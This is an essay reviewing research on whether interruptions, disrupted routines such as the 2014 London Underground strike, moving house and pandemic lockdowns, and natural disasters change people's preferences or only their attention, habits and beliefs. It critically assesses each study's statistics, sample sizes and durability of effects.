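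In Study 3, 167 adults chose between premium cotton bed sheets for $79 and standard ones for $39. The interruption this time was a task of thinking of words that begin with N, D and K. Among participants given no extra instruction, it raised the share choosing the premium sheets from 20% to 47% (p = 0.01). Liu told the other participants to "form a concrete, detailed view of the information" before deciding, and those who were interrupted saw this instruction only when they returned to the choice. With the instruction, 24% of interrupted participants and 28% of uninterrupted ones chose the premium sheets, so the interruption no longer raised the share.

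Study 4 was about sensitivity to price. Liu asked 262 adults to imagine hiring a car on holiday in Florida, with the option of upgrading from a $50-a-day saloon to a convertible. The upgrade cost $10 a day for some and $20 for others. Without an interruption, 53% upgraded at $10 and 29% at $20. After an interruption, the figures were 43% and 42%, which suggests that price had little influence.

### Attention or a new taste?

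Counting backwards in sevens gives people no new information about parks or sheets, so new beliefs are an unlikely explanation. The remaining explanations are attention, intrinsic preferences and noise.

Study 3 is the best evidence that the interruption affected people's attention rather than what they valued. Of those who were interrupted and told to look at the details, only 24% chose the more expensive sheets, close to the 20% who did so with neither an interruption nor an instruction. If the interruption had made people care more about good cotton for its own sake, the instruction should not have changed their choice, because it gave them no new facts.

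Among uninterrupted participants, 28% chose premium cotton with the instruction and 20% without it, so the instruction did not by itself lead people to choose the cheaper sheets. Liu also used the instruction's effect on interrupted participants to argue against another explanation, that people had got used to the idea of premium cotton during the break and now saw standard cotton as a step down. If so, they should still have seen it that way when they read the details.

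Study 4 also fits poorly with a new taste for convertibles. Someone who had come to like them more should upgrade more often at both prices, yet at $10 the interrupted participants upgraded less often than the others, though this difference could easily be due to chance. Liu's explanation is that uninterrupted participants noticed that $10 was a bargain and interrupted ones didn't, since people in a pilot study had expected to pay about $35 for the upgrade. But $20 is also well below $35, so it is hard to see why that price should have put the uninterrupted participants off.

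Psychologists who hold that people construct their preferences when asked might not accept a choice between attention and preference. If they are right, the weight someone gives to price is part of her preference, and she had no settled weight before she looked. Dewey's man in the suit shop was in the same position. On this view the interruption did change people's preferences, but only for about as long as they took to choose. A machine that learned from those choices would still be wrong to predict the same ones next week.

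### How much the four experiments can bear

These experiments were small. Study 1 had about 64 people in each group, so the 95% confidence interval for the effect of the interruption is wide, from about 4 to 34 percentage points. The p-values are also close to 0.05, the conventional limit for statistical significance. They were 0.04 for both results in Study 2 and 0.05 for the crucial interactions in Studies 3 and 4. When an effect is real and the samples are large enough, some p-values usually fall far below the limit. A run of results near it can be luck, but it can also happen when researchers try several analyses or leave failed studies unpublished. In 2008 few psychologists registered their plans in advance, so readers had no way to check for this.

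Some of the statistics reported for Study 4 don't match its sample size. With about 65 people in each of four groups, a difference between 29% and 42% gives a chi-squared value of about 2.4 and a p-value of about 0.12. Liu reports 5.42 and a p-value below 0.025, and the statistics for the other significant or near-significant comparisons are also about twice as large as they should be. The test of whether the interruption changed people's response to price is consistent with the sample size. So there is still some evidence for reduced price sensitivity, but the increase in upgrades at $20 is not statistically significant on its own.

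The participants' choices were also hypothetical. They didn't have to visit the park or sleep on the sheets they chose, so forgetting the 70-mile drive had no consequences, and they might have remembered it if they had to make the trip. No one appears to have published an attempt to replicate any of the four experiments exactly, which is a serious gap for findings this old. I trust the general idea that a break can shift attention more than I trust any of the percentages or a reward function fitted to them.

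### Later research on interruption and risk

*The Effect of an Interruption on Risk Decisions* (Kupor, Liu and Amir, 2018) reports seven studies in which a brief interruption led people to take more financial risk. The researchers attribute this to seeing the options twice, a different explanation from the one Liu gave ten years earlier. A gamble feels less novel the second time, so people are less apprehensive about it. When the researchers made the gamble feel new again after the break, the effect disappeared. Time pressure and longer thinking often did not produce the same effect.

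This explains the gambles in the 2008 experiments better than it explains the parks, since a long drive isn't frightening. It also doesn't require a new intrinsic preference, because the extra boldness goes away when the options seem new. But the seven studies are not an independent check, because Liu was one of the researchers.

Nicholas and Cohen (2016), in *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process*, showed 159 students sets of four gambles, each with four possible payouts. Students had to click on each payout to see it, so the researchers could record what they looked at and in what order. Half of the trials were interrupted partway through for eight seconds, during which the students checked multiplications or judged whether a rotated letter R was a mirror image.

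After the break, students looked at more payouts than in the same stretch of an uninterrupted trial, and many went back to the top left corner, where they usually began. They had partly started again, though they seemed to remember some of what they had seen. But the break hardly changed how they searched. With or without one, students showed little preference early in a trial between reading one gamble at a time and comparing a single column across gambles. Later they leaned towards reading one gamble at a time. Only one of the two groups showed any sign that the break affected this pattern, and the evidence was weak. Students also won about as much money with a break as without one. The data favoured no difference over a difference by roughly three to one in one group and four to one in the other.

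These students looked at more details after the break, whereas Liu's account might suggest that people would skip them. But Liu's account concerns people who have already taken everything in, and Nicholas and Cohen interrupted students who hadn't finished reading. They also didn't measure whether the break made students bolder. Their results therefore count against the idea that any interruption changes how people decide, but leave Liu's narrower claim open.

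The type of interruption may also matter. Liu used dull, neutral tasks. *Please do interrupt, but nicely!* (Kapoor and Sahay, 2022) reports six studies in which pleasant interruptions lowered people's ratings of products they had seen beforehand and raised their ratings of products they saw afterward. Unpleasant interruptions had the opposite effects. A friendly phone call could therefore lower a shopper's opinion of a kettle she had just seen, without any change in the kettle or in what she wants from one.

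### Missing the punch line

Interruptions can also affect choices that have nothing to do with the interrupted activity. Kupor, Reich and Shiv (2015), in *Can't finish what you started?*, showed people a clip of a comedian telling a story. One group saw the whole clip. For a second group the video broke down just before the punch line, and for a third it broke down earlier, before the final joke had begun. Everyone then imagined shopping for five kinds of product, such as luggage and cake, and for each could buy one of two items or keep looking.

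People who had missed the punch line chose to buy 2.50 times out of five on average, against 1.48 for those who saw the whole clip and 1.79 for those whose video failed earlier. The researchers argue that a break at the climax leaves people with an unsatisfied need for closure, which they try to satisfy by settling something else. In a second experiment, people who had missed the punch line agreed more strongly that the clip was unfinished business for them, and this statistically accounted for part of their greater willingness to buy.

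Participants might instead have wanted to take their minds off the broken video. To test this, the researchers replaced buying with reading more about the products, which distracts people without settling a decision. Missing the punch line then made no difference.

In the last experiment, participants made a choice they believed was real. They looked at up to fourteen chocolates, one at a time, and could stop when they found one they wanted to receive. (They later got 60 cents instead.) Those who had missed the punch line looked at 4.7 chocolates on average, compared with 7.0 for the others. They had also reported a slightly greater need for closure than the others before choosing, but there was no difference afterward. The change in the gap between the groups was not significant (p = 0.12), so the experiment doesn't establish that picking a chocolate satisfied the need.

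People whose video was interrupted wanted to finish something, and buying let them do that. These results don't suggest that the interruption made them like luggage more. If the desire to finish passes within minutes, it is closer to hunger than to a preference change. A shop that recorded only purchases couldn't tell the difference, and might conclude that its customers especially liked what they bought.

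Exclusions and a small sample weaken the evidence. The researchers excluded 50 of the 137 people in the first experiment, 73 of 219 in the test of distraction and 20 of 101 in the chocolate experiment. If the exclusions removed different sorts of people from each group, random assignment no longer makes the groups comparable. The second experiment excluded nobody, but it had just 44 participants and its effect on purchases was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.053).

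Whether people can return to what they were doing also seems to matter. Kupor (2016), in *Consumers, interrupted*, found that temporarily interrupting a persuasive message could make people think about it more, and so find it more convincing than an uninterrupted one. If they could not return to the message, they thought less about unrelated material that came next. People therefore sometimes come back from an interruption curious, rather than careless about details.

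### Going back to unfinished tasks

Dewey described desire as a push to resume a blocked activity. Psychologists tested a similar idea in the 1920s. Kurt Lewin, a German psychologist, thought that forming an intention creates a tension that lasts until the person fulfills the intention. If so, people should resume unfinished tasks when they can, and remember them better than finished ones.

Lewin's student Bluma Zeigarnik tested the first prediction in 1927. She gave people about twenty small tasks, interrupted half of them, and later asked which tasks they remembered. They recalled more of the interrupted ones, a result now known as the Zeigarnik effect. Maria Ovsiankina, another of his students, tested the second a year later. Her participants returned to interrupted tasks, or showed signs of wanting to, 91% of the time, which is now called the Ovsiankina effect.

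Later research supports the tendency to resume interrupted tasks, but not the better memory for them. Ghibellini and Meier (2025), in *Interruption, recall and resumption*, pooled the results of 59 publications. With Zeigarnik's own data excluded, people recalled 0.99 interrupted tasks for every finished one, so unfinished tasks had no general advantage in recall.

Part of the original effect came from the way Zeigarnik calculated it. She divided interrupted tasks by finished tasks for each person and then averaged the ratios. Suppose one person recalls 8 interrupted tasks and 4 finished ones, and another recalls 4 and 8. Between them they recall 12 of each kind, but the average of their ratios is well above one:

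$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{8}{4} + \frac{4}{8}\right) = 1.25, \qquad \text{whereas} \qquad \frac{8 + 4}{4 + 8} = 1$$

Zeigarnik's own ratio falls from 1.90 to 1.61 when calculated the second way, but it is still large. Ghibellini and Meier suggest that her participants were in awe of professors and therefore more involved in the tasks than people are today. Their own figures give limited support for this, since the ratio was lowest (0.88) in experiments that put people under pressure to achieve and highest (1.07) in relaxed ones. However, one older experiment found the opposite among highly ambitious students, so the explanation could still be right for the kind of people Zeigarnik tested.

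Recalling tasks on request is also a narrow measure of whether they are on someone's mind. A person might lie awake over an unfinished report and still do no better on Zeigarnik's test. *Unfinished work tasks and work-related thoughts during off-job time* (Wendsche, Weigelt and Syrek, 2026) is a separate meta-analysis of whether unfinished work stays on people's minds.

Ghibellini and Meier found an average resumption rate of 67% across 21 publications, with rates ranging from 36% to 100%. They point out that this is above 50%, but there is no reason to expect a 50% rate from people who no longer have the goal. Someone left alone with a puzzle for twenty minutes might well pick it up even if she had never seen it before. A better comparison would be with people who had finished the puzzle or never started it. Ghibellini and Meier acknowledge that they could not calculate a proper baseline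 because the experiments differed too much.

Several experiments help distinguish whether people resume an interrupted task because they still want to finish it or because they are bored. Wera Mahler found in 1933 that people went back to interrupted tasks even when she offered them interesting alternatives. In a 2020 experiment, 875 people playing an online game saw a message that cited a network problem and told them to wait for a minute. About 74% dismissed the message and carried on, though they may have preferred playing to waiting. Liking an activity is also a different motive from wanting to finish it, and Johnmarshall Reeve and colleagues showed in 1986 that people will keep working on puzzles they have already completed.

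In experiments on interrupted tasks, people were less likely to return to a task if they had done a similar one in the meantime. This suggests that people often kept a broader goal after the interruption, such as making something, which another task could satisfy. The violinist who takes up conducting may also be satisfying a broader goal through a different activity. In an experiment with 40 students, Kenneth McGraw and Jirina Fiala found that promising payment also made students less likely to return to an interrupted jigsaw puzzle. They concluded that the money had replaced the students' goal of finishing the puzzle with the goal of taking part, so the students had no further reason to finish once they had taken part. Unlike an intrinsic preference, a preference for something as a means should lapse in this way once the end is secure.

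*Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World* treats people's return to unfinished tasks as a sign that the tasks persist in memory and guide later decisions. The lack of a recall advantage for unfinished tasks doesn't refute this, because a goal may affect what people do without being easier to recall. In a 1969 experiment, some patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, which causes severe amnesia, went back to a puzzle they could not remember starting. But they had twenty minutes to fill, and the experimenter admitted that his manner or chance remarks might have prompted them.

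Resumption is reasonable evidence that goals usually survive a short interruption, but weak evidence about longer ones. Outside the laboratory, people go back less reliably than Ovsiankina's participants did. *Interruption science as a research field* reports that they never resume about a quarter of interrupted activities and can take up to 25 minutes to return to the others. We can't tell from this figure how often people had stopped caring about the activity they dropped. An office worker who never goes back to a half-written report may have lost interest in it, or a colleague may have finished it while she was on the phone.

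## Natural experiments on disrupted routines

Psychologists can interrupt someone's puzzle, but to see who changes route when a city's railway shuts for two days, they have to wait for an event such as a strike. Researchers call such an event a natural experiment if it disrupts some people and spares others who are otherwise much the same, so that the second group's behaviour indicates what the first would have done without the disruption. These disruptions last longer than laboratory ones, and people make real choices during them. But nobody assigns people to the two groups at random, and researchers usually see only what people do.

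### A two-day strike on the London Underground

London Underground workers began a 48-hour strike on the evening of 4 February 2014. It closed 171 of the network's 270 stations for at least part of that time, and normal service returned on Friday 7 February. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2017) asked whether people who had to travel to work differently went back to their old route afterwards. In forced experimentation, a constraint makes people try an option they already had.

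In their 2015 working paper, Larcom and colleagues use travel-card data to follow 18,113 commuters who used the Underground between 7 and 10 in the morning on every normal working day from 19 January to 15 February, and on at least one strike day. The published article seems to use a larger sample, since Ormerod, in *Mind the gap* (2017), reports nearly 100,000 commuters. The published abstract gives the same main conclusions, but the article's percentages may differ from the working paper's.

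A simple before-and-after comparison would not be enough, because people change their journeys for all sorts of reasons. Larcom and colleagues therefore use a difference-in-differences comparison. They measure how much the affected commuters' behaviour changed, then subtract the change among unaffected commuters over the same days:

$$m_{it} = \alpha_i + \beta\,\text{post}_t + \gamma\,(\text{post}_t \times \text{affected}_i) + \varepsilon_{it}$$

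Here $m_{it}$ is 1 if commuter i makes her usual journey on day t and 0 if she doesn't. Her usual journey is the one between the entry and exit stations she used most often before the strike. The term $\alpha_i$ allows for some people varying their journeys more than others, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is noise. The number β is the change after the strike among unaffected commuters, and γ is the extra change among affected ones.

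It is hard to tell who was affected, because the cards record where people enter and leave but not where they change trains. The researchers try three definitions: anyone who made a different journey from usual during the strike, anyone whose usual entry or exit station closed, and anyone whose journey times changed a lot on strike days, for instance by at least 20% in either direction.

| Who counts as affected | Extra fall in usual journeys, all commuters (points) | Extra switching, perfectly regular commuters (points) |
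|---|---|---|
| Made a different journey during the strike | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| Usual entry or exit station closed | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Journey time changed by a factor of 1.2 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Journey time changed by a factor of 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Journey time changed by a factor of 2 | 1.1 | 2.8 |

The last column covers 6,946 people who had made exactly the same journey every morning before the strike. Larcom and colleagues count a person as a switcher if they made a different journey on Friday 14 February, the last working day in the data.

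The researchers trust the highest estimate most because the commuters counted as unaffected under its definition hardly changed their behaviour, as expected on a network that hadn't changed. Under the closed-station definition, commuters counted as unaffected made their usual journey 4.7 points less often after the strike. The researchers take this as a sign that the strike had affected many of them too, for example by closing the station where they changed trains.

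The result may have a simpler explanation, because some decline is normal even among unaffected commuters. Suppose a commuter tosses a coin each morning to choose between two stations. If she happens to use one of them on six of the first ten mornings, the researchers would call it her usual station. In the following weeks she would use it about half the time, so her figure would fall from 60% to 50% although nothing about her had changed. The different-journey definition may hide this decline, because its comparison group consists of people who kept to their usual journey even during a strike.

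The different-journey definition also lets people's own choices determine who counts as affected. Someone who started a new job on the Wednesday of the strike would count as affected, and then as a switcher the following week, even if she had learned nothing from the strike. Commuters don't choose whether their station closes, so the closed-station definition is a fairer test, though it misses people whose interchange closed. Among commuters who enter and leave on the same line, and so probably don't change trains, the closed-station estimate rises from 0.9 to 2.1 points. The increase supports the researchers' worry about missed cases, but the estimate is still only half of the different-journey estimate for the same people.

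### Most commuters went back

Even the largest estimate implies that the strike's two days of delays changed the later route of only about 5% of affected commuters with a regular routine. A 2015 University of Cambridge summary also puts the share who kept their new route at about 5%.

Other transport disruptions had similar results. *Cracks in the Wall* (Verplanken, Roy and Whitmarsh, 2018) describes a study of the 2012 London Olympics, when many commuters changed their route, hours or means of transport. Most reverted after the games. After an eight-day motorway closure in Japan, many drivers returned to their cars, but some who had tried public transport stayed with it because they learned they had been wrong about travel times.

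The data in the London study also end eight days after the strike, so they can't show whether a "lasting" change continued beyond that. A commuter who was still trying out routes on 14 February would count as a switcher. But the sample leaves out anyone who gave up the Underground for a bicycle or a bus, and the strike may have changed those people's habits most.

Without disruption, commuters' preferences seem fairly stable, at least on average. *Do Railway Commuters Exhibit Consistent Route Choice Rationality Across Different Contexts* (2025) found that Tokyo rail commuters' preferences for route attributes stayed stable across seasons. The average could still be stable if individuals' preferences changed in opposite directions.

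### Why nobody had tried the better route

Affected commuters' journeys became about 1% shorter after the strike, relative to everyone else's, or about 20 seconds on an average trip of 32 minutes. If the whole saving came from the 5% who switched, they each saved nearly seven minutes in each direction. It seems odd that they hadn't already found a route that much faster.

A standard rule for rational search says that an untried route is worth trying as long as the cost of trying it, c, is below the expected gain:

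$$c < \int_z^\infty (x - z)\, dF(x)$$

A commuter's present route has value z, a new route has value x, and F describes her beliefs about x. Only values of x above z count toward the gain from trying the new route, because she can go back if it is worse. Larcom and colleagues estimate the gain at 40 seconds a day for four years, which they value at about £380. Keeping to the present route would be justified only if trying another for one day cost more than this, which they find implausible. They conclude that people experiment too little.

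But F is what the commuter expects, and the researchers estimated it from what actually happened. They acknowledge that her expectations may have been too pessimistic, in which case she followed the rule correctly from a false belief. In the published abstract, which is a little more cautious than the working paper, they say that search costs "alone" are unlikely to explain the behaviour.

Thomadsen and Seetharaman (2018), in *The Strategic Effects of State-Dependent Consumer Preferences*, report that when a company withdrew all its employees' health insurance plans and made them choose from a new menu with no default, the employees ended up with individually better plans. Without such a disruption, most households buy the same policy they had the year before. An observer who inferred the employees' preferences from years of renewals would have been wrong.

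### New information or new tastes?

Larcom and colleagues think the strike taught commuters about the network. The Underground map is a diagram that distorts distances. Covent Garden and Leicester Square are 260 metres apart, but many people take the train between them. The researchers compared true and printed distances between each station and its neighbours within two kilometres. If the strike worked by correcting false beliefs, it should have changed more journeys where the map is more misleading.

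Greater distortion went with more switching, most clearly among people whose own station closed. The researchers measured distortion as one minus the correlation between the two sets of distances. For each increase of 0.1, the rate at which people returned to their usual entry station after it had closed fell by a further 1.6 points. The pattern was much less consistent when the researchers identified affected commuters by journey time instead. Affected commuters on slow lines also seemed more likely to switch, but this result was not statistically significant when "affected" meant that a commuter's own station had closed.

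There is no obvious reason why a new taste for walking would be related to errors in a map, so this is good evidence that beliefs changed. A route to work is also mostly a means of getting there, so a commuter who switches after learning that another route is quicker changes her extrinsic preferences but not necessarily her intrinsic ones.

The researchers argue that all the old routes were open again after the strike, so a commuter who took a new one must have preferred it. They infer that she had failed to find her best route before the strike. This inference assumes that she wanted the same things from a journey in January as in mid-February, but her tastes may have changed.

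One commuter quoted by the BBC took a Thames river boat during the strike. "The boat is a great journey," he said, and he thought he would take it home too. Perhaps he would always have liked the boat but hadn't known it, or perhaps he used to care only about speed and the trip gave him a taste for the view. Under either explanation, he would take the boat again once the trains were running. When a new route is quicker, the time saved supports the first explanation, but time savings can't explain a switch to a slower, more pleasant route.

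A better test would give some commuters accurate times and crowding figures for every route, without a strike. If as many of them switched as after a strike, information would be enough to explain the result. If they switched only after trying the routes, the experience mattered, though they might still have learned something from it that no timetable could show.

A commuter may also have known about the other route for years without considering it when leaving for work. Larcom and colleagues argue that habit can't explain their results, because new habits take much longer than two days to form. *A Longitudinal Study Examining Physical Activity Habit Formation* (2026) is consistent with this. It tracked 41 people trying to exercise more during pandemic lockdowns, and their habits strengthened over twelve weeks, at very different speeds. The travel card data also show some commuters alternating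 between old and new routes before settling on one, which doesn't look automatic. But a strike could break an old habit in much less time than a new one takes to form.

### Moving house and the habit discontinuity hypothesis

The psychologists Verplanken, Roy and Whitmarsh define a habit as an automatic association between a cue and a response, which people acquire through repetition and reward. Once the association is strong enough, the cue can set off the behaviour without any goal. Verplanken and Wood (2006), in *Interventions to Break and Create Consumer Habits*, argued that changing people's beliefs and intentions is therefore unlikely to change what they do out of habit. They suggested giving people information when something has already disrupted the cues. This became the habit discontinuity hypothesis, the idea that attempts to change behaviour work better after a move or a similar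 disruption.

The main support for the mechanism comes from a 2005 study of students who transferred to a new university. Wendy Wood and colleagues looked at how often the students exercised, read the newspaper and watched television. When the old cues were missing, students' behaviour came to depend on what they intended to do. When old cues, such as a roommate who read the paper, were present again, the old habits continued.

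These students may not have changed their minds. A student who had long intended to watch less television might finally do so because she no longer walked past a set on her way to bed. Her behaviour after the move would then be better evidence of what she had wanted all along than her behaviour before it. A learner that treated the disrupted period as noise would assume the opposite.

Verplanken and Roy (2016), in *Empowering interventions to promote sustainable lifestyles*, tested the hypothesis on 800 participants in Peterborough, England. Half had moved house in the previous six months, and the researchers matched them with participants who hadn't. Half of each group then received help with living more sustainably. According to SLRG's *HABiT (Habits, attitudes, and behaviours in transition)*, a local environmental charity interviewed these participants at home and gave them tailored advice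 and free items.

Participants reported how often they performed 25 environmental behaviours, at the start and eight weeks later. These included taking shorter showers, washing clothes at 30 degrees and not using the car for short trips (*Capitalise on life transitions to instil better environmental behaviours, say researchers*, 2016). The help worked better for people who had recently moved, even after the researchers allowed for earlier behaviour, habits, intentions and values. Preliminary results in *Habits, attitudes and behaviours in transition (HABITs)* (Roy and Verplanken, 2013) showed a significant improvement only among people who had received help and had been in their new home for 1 to 13 weeks. SLRG describes the effect as small.

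Self-reports are a weakness here because people might exaggerate to please the charity. But the charity also visited settled households, so exaggeration would explain the difference only if new arrivals were keener to please. A more serious problem is that researchers can't randomly assign people to move house. Someone who has just moved may also have changed jobs or had a baby. She also has to make practical decisions about bins, buses and heating, so advice is more useful to her than to someone who made those decisions years ago. The experiment therefore supports giving advice after a move, but it doesn't show that the advice works because moving breaks habits, or that anyone came to care more about the environment.

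Other tests have had mixed results. A free travel pass increased the use of public transport only among people who had changed home or workplace in the previous three months. But a German campaign for sustainable consumption seemed to work better on people in stable circumstances than on those who had moved or had a first child. Verplanken, Roy and Whitmarsh suggest that the campaign came too late, about six months after the move or birth. That could be right, but it is an explanation after the fact. They also report that only one study, of new parents, had followed the effects over a longer period.

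Old habits may survive long after people stop acting on them. *Old habits die hard* (Walker, Thomas and Verplanken) studied staff at an environmental charity that moved its headquarters to another town. Right after the move, travel habits weakened equally in staff who changed their means of transport and those who didn't. Among those who changed, the old habit faded gradually over the following weeks. *Habit and climate change* (Verplanken and Whitmarsh, 2021) likewise argues that the memory traces behind a habit are hard to erase. A former driver who now takes the train may therefore go back to driving if the old cues return, even if her opinion of trains hasn't changed.

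### Routines after the lockdowns

Pandemic lockdowns disrupted daily life for far longer than a typical strike. In Jiading, a district of Shanghai, *Who continued travelling by bus in different periods of COVID-19?* (2025) found that only 17.7% of bus users kept their pre-lockdown travel habits afterwards. Regular commuters were especially likely to stop using buses or to switch to using them for other trips.

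Shanghai's longer disruption is only one possible reason its results differ so much from London's. Nearly everyone in Shanghai went through the lockdown, so there was no unaffected group to compare the bus users with, and some bus users would have moved, changed jobs or left school anyway. Those who kept their travel patterns included schoolchildren, parents taking them to school, and employees. Many of these people had to be in the same place at the same time as before, whatever they preferred.

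Australia offers a better comparison because lockdowns lasted much longer in some states than in others. *A new equilibrium* (2025) compares working from home in Victoria, New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory with the other five states and territories, before, during and after the lockdowns. Every state was trying to eliminate the virus, so the differences in length came mainly from local outbreaks. This makes it easier to separate the effect of a long lockdown from everything else the pandemic changed. But the comparison can't show whether people kept working from home because they had come to like it, because they had bought a desk, or because their employer had given up the office.

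People's own accounts help here. In *It just isn't the same* (2025), older Americans described routines that still hadn't come back three years after the pandemic began. A 61-year-old woman saw less of her friends and guessed that they had "got out of the habit". A 74-year-old man hadn't gone back to his gym. A 71-year-old woman said her routine had disappeared and she was trying to rebuild it, so she still wanted it. Another woman blamed inertia and said her friends' routines had changed too. Even if she still preferred her old social life, she could hardly restore it alone.

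## Surveys before and after disasters, recessions and the pandemic

The older Americans who lost their routines in the pandemic could describe how their lives had changed, but nobody had recorded what they wanted beforehand. Economists sometimes have such a record, because they regularly ask large numbers of people standard questions about their preferences, and a disaster occasionally strikes between surveys.

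Most of these questions are about three kinds of preference. Risk preference is how willing someone is to accept uncertainty for the chance of a better outcome. Time preference is how much she would give up to have something sooner. Social preferences include how much she would sacrifice to help others, repay a kindness or punish a wrong. Anyone who assumes that tastes are stable, as Stigler and Becker did, would expect an earthquake to leave all three unchanged.

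### How much answers vary without a disaster

People rarely give exactly the same answers twice, even in ordinary times. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, pooled surveys in which 579,114 people had answered questions about risk more than once. They weren't looking for the effects of disasters, so their figures can serve as a baseline.

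| Kind of measure | Example | Reliability | Average correlation with other measures of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | How willing are you to take risks? | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Frequency | Number of alcoholic drinks in the past week | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Behaviour in a task | Share of risky choices in a set of lotteries | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Reliability is the share of the variation between people that isn't random error. A reliability of 0.25 means that three quarters of the variation in how boldly people play a lottery game is random error. The figure for frequency is an average over very different activities, from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical risks. A person's answers also agree less the further apart the surveys are, so attitudes to risk probably drift over the years even without a disaster. Self-ratings are most stable in middle age.

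Low reliability can hide a real change. Suppose a person's answer x is the sum of her actual preference τ and an error ε that is different each time:

$$x = \tau + \varepsilon, \qquad \rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\tau)}{\mathrm{Var}(\tau) + \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}$$

Here ρ is the reliability. If an earthquake shifts everyone's preference by d standard deviations of τ, the answers shift by only d√ρ of their own standard deviations. When ρ is 0.25, a preference shift of 0.2 therefore appears as a shift of 0.1 in the answers. Researchers would then need about 1,570 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the shift, compared with about 390 if their measure had no noise.

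Measurement noise can also be mistaken for change. At a reliability of 0.25, someone who scores one standard deviation above average today will score, on average, only a quarter of a standard deviation above it next time. If a researcher selected the people who took the most risks in a test before an earthquake and tested them again afterwards, they would appear far more cautious, even if the earthquake had not changed their preferences.

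Group averages are safer because independent errors mostly cancel out, though errors that affect everyone at once do not. For example, if interviewers visit people at home before a disaster and telephone them afterwards, the switch alone may shift the whole sample's answers.

Different measures of risk preference are also only weakly correlated, at 0.17 on average and about 0.1 or lower between measures of different kinds. Differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in these correlations, so noise isn't the main reason they are low. People who gamble less after a flood may therefore drive no more cautiously than before.

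### Two earthquakes in Tirana

*Shaking Things Up* (Beine, Charness and colleagues, 2020) uses a survey originally meant to study emigration from Albania. Interviewers began stopping people in the streets of the capital, Tirana, on 31 August 2019. A magnitude 5.6 earthquake struck on 21 September, and a magnitude 6.4 earthquake killed 52 people on 26 November. The interviewers continued until 30 December, so the survey happened to include 198 people interviewed before the first earthquake, 999 between the two and 305 after the second.

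Each person received 100 tokens, worth about eight euro cents apiece, and could bet any number of them with an even chance of tripling or losing the amount bet. People gambled 41.7 tokens on average before the first earthquake, 33.6 after it and 23.4 after the second. Adjusting for differences between the groups in age, sex, marital status and education barely changed the result. The total fall was about four times the gap between men and women in the amount gambled.

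People also became less patient. They could take 1,000 lek straight away or a larger sum in a month, and the interviewer raised the delayed sum in steps from 1,100 to 2,590 lek. After the earthquakes, people needed a larger delayed sum before they would agree to wait. However, 717 of the 1,502 people interviewed refused even the largest delayed payment, and the researchers acknowledge that some may have doubted it would arrive. If the earthquakes increased that doubt, people would have seemed less patient without valuing the future any less.

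The 198 early interviews make this study unusual. Most researchers arrive after a disaster and have to compare badly damaged places with less damaged ones, sometimes years later. Cautious people may have avoided living in the badly damaged places, or may have moved away by the time researchers arrive.

But nobody in Tirana played the game twice, so the researchers can't say which people changed. Testing the same people again would have been of limited help. If the game was as unreliable as the average task of its kind, the change in one person's investment between sittings would have a standard deviation of about 39 tokens even without an earthquake.

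The groups could also have differed because different sorts of people agreed to take part. About 63% of those approached agreed, and this share rose slowly over the four months without jumping after either earthquake, so selection is unlikely to explain such a large fall. A bigger limitation is that the interviews ended 34 days after the second earthquake. People were gambling less that December, but the difference might have gone by spring, so we can't yet call it a preference change.

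### How long the effects last

Studies with longer follow-up don't agree. Thamarapani and Rockmore (2020), in *The Stability and Evolution of Risk Attitudes and Time Preferences After a Disaster*, compared people from communities hit by the 2006 earthquake in Yogyakarta, Indonesia, with people from neighbouring communities that escaped it. They grouped people by where they had lived before the earthquake, so that later moves couldn't distort the comparison. A year after the earthquake, they found strong effects that differed between men and women. Within eight years these effects had completely disappeared, and the researchers suggest that recovery efforts helped to shorten them.

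The effects of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami seem to have been even briefer. Ingwersen, Frankenberg and Thomas (2023), in *Evolution of Risk Aversion over Five Years after a Major Natural Disaster*, asked survivors to choose between hypothetical streams of income. At first, people directly exposed to the tsunami chose riskier streams than people who weren't, but from a year later on there was no sign of a difference. But *The Heterogeneous Impacts of Natural Disasters on Risk Preferences in Indonesia* (2021) reports that people stayed more cautious for a decade after disasters, especially after earthquakes, which are deadlier than more common kinds of disaster.

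Some of the best evidence for a lasting effect comes from Vietnam, where Typhoon Ketsana brought far more rain to some villages than others in September 2009. *The Impact of Natural Disasters on Risk Preferences, Subjective Expectations, and Related Behavior* (Kiely and Sugastti, 2026) uses surveys of the same 572 heads of household in 2008, 2010 and 2013. For each additional standard deviation of excess rain (about 30 millimetres per day), risk aversion was 0.11 standard deviations higher after one year and 0.14 higher after four. These increases are only about a third of a point and 0.4 of a point on a scale from 0 to 10. Even the wettest and driest villages would differ by only about one point after a year.

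Kiely and Sugastti conclude that people in wetter villages hadn't become more cautious simply because they expected more storms. These villagers expected more storms in 2010, but by 2013 their expectations had returned to normal while the extra caution remained. Pessimism about their own future well-being accounted for much more of that caution. But pessimism is also a belief about the future, so this evidence rules out only one belief as the explanation.

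### The pandemic in Guatemala, Burkina Faso and the Netherlands

Covid-19 reached nearly everybody, which makes comparison groups hard to find. Castillo and Hernandez (2025), in *Persistence of Individual and Social Preferences in Rural Settings*, interviewed 1,262 farming households in highland Guatemala in late 2019 and again in the middle of 2020, 2021 and 2022. On a scale from 0 to 10, the household heads' willingness to take risks rose from 4.5 to about 6.4 in 2020, stayed there in 2021 and fell back to 5.0 in 2022. Their distrust of other people, on a scale from 1 to 4, rose from 3.0 to about 3.5 and remained there. They also became steadily more likely to say that others wouldn't help them.

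Two tropical storms hit the region in November 2020, and 43% of the households were in communities that suffered badly. The changes in these households' answers did not differ noticeably from those in other households. Castillo and Hernandez suggest that the pandemic was so large a shock that it overwhelmed the effect of the storms.

The first round took place in person and the other three by telephone. This change probably doesn't explain the rise in risk-taking, because the score fell again while the interviews were still by telephone. It could explain the rise in distrust, which began with the telephone interviews and never reversed. People may trust others less when asked by telephone, even if the caller is one of the local women who had interviewed them before.

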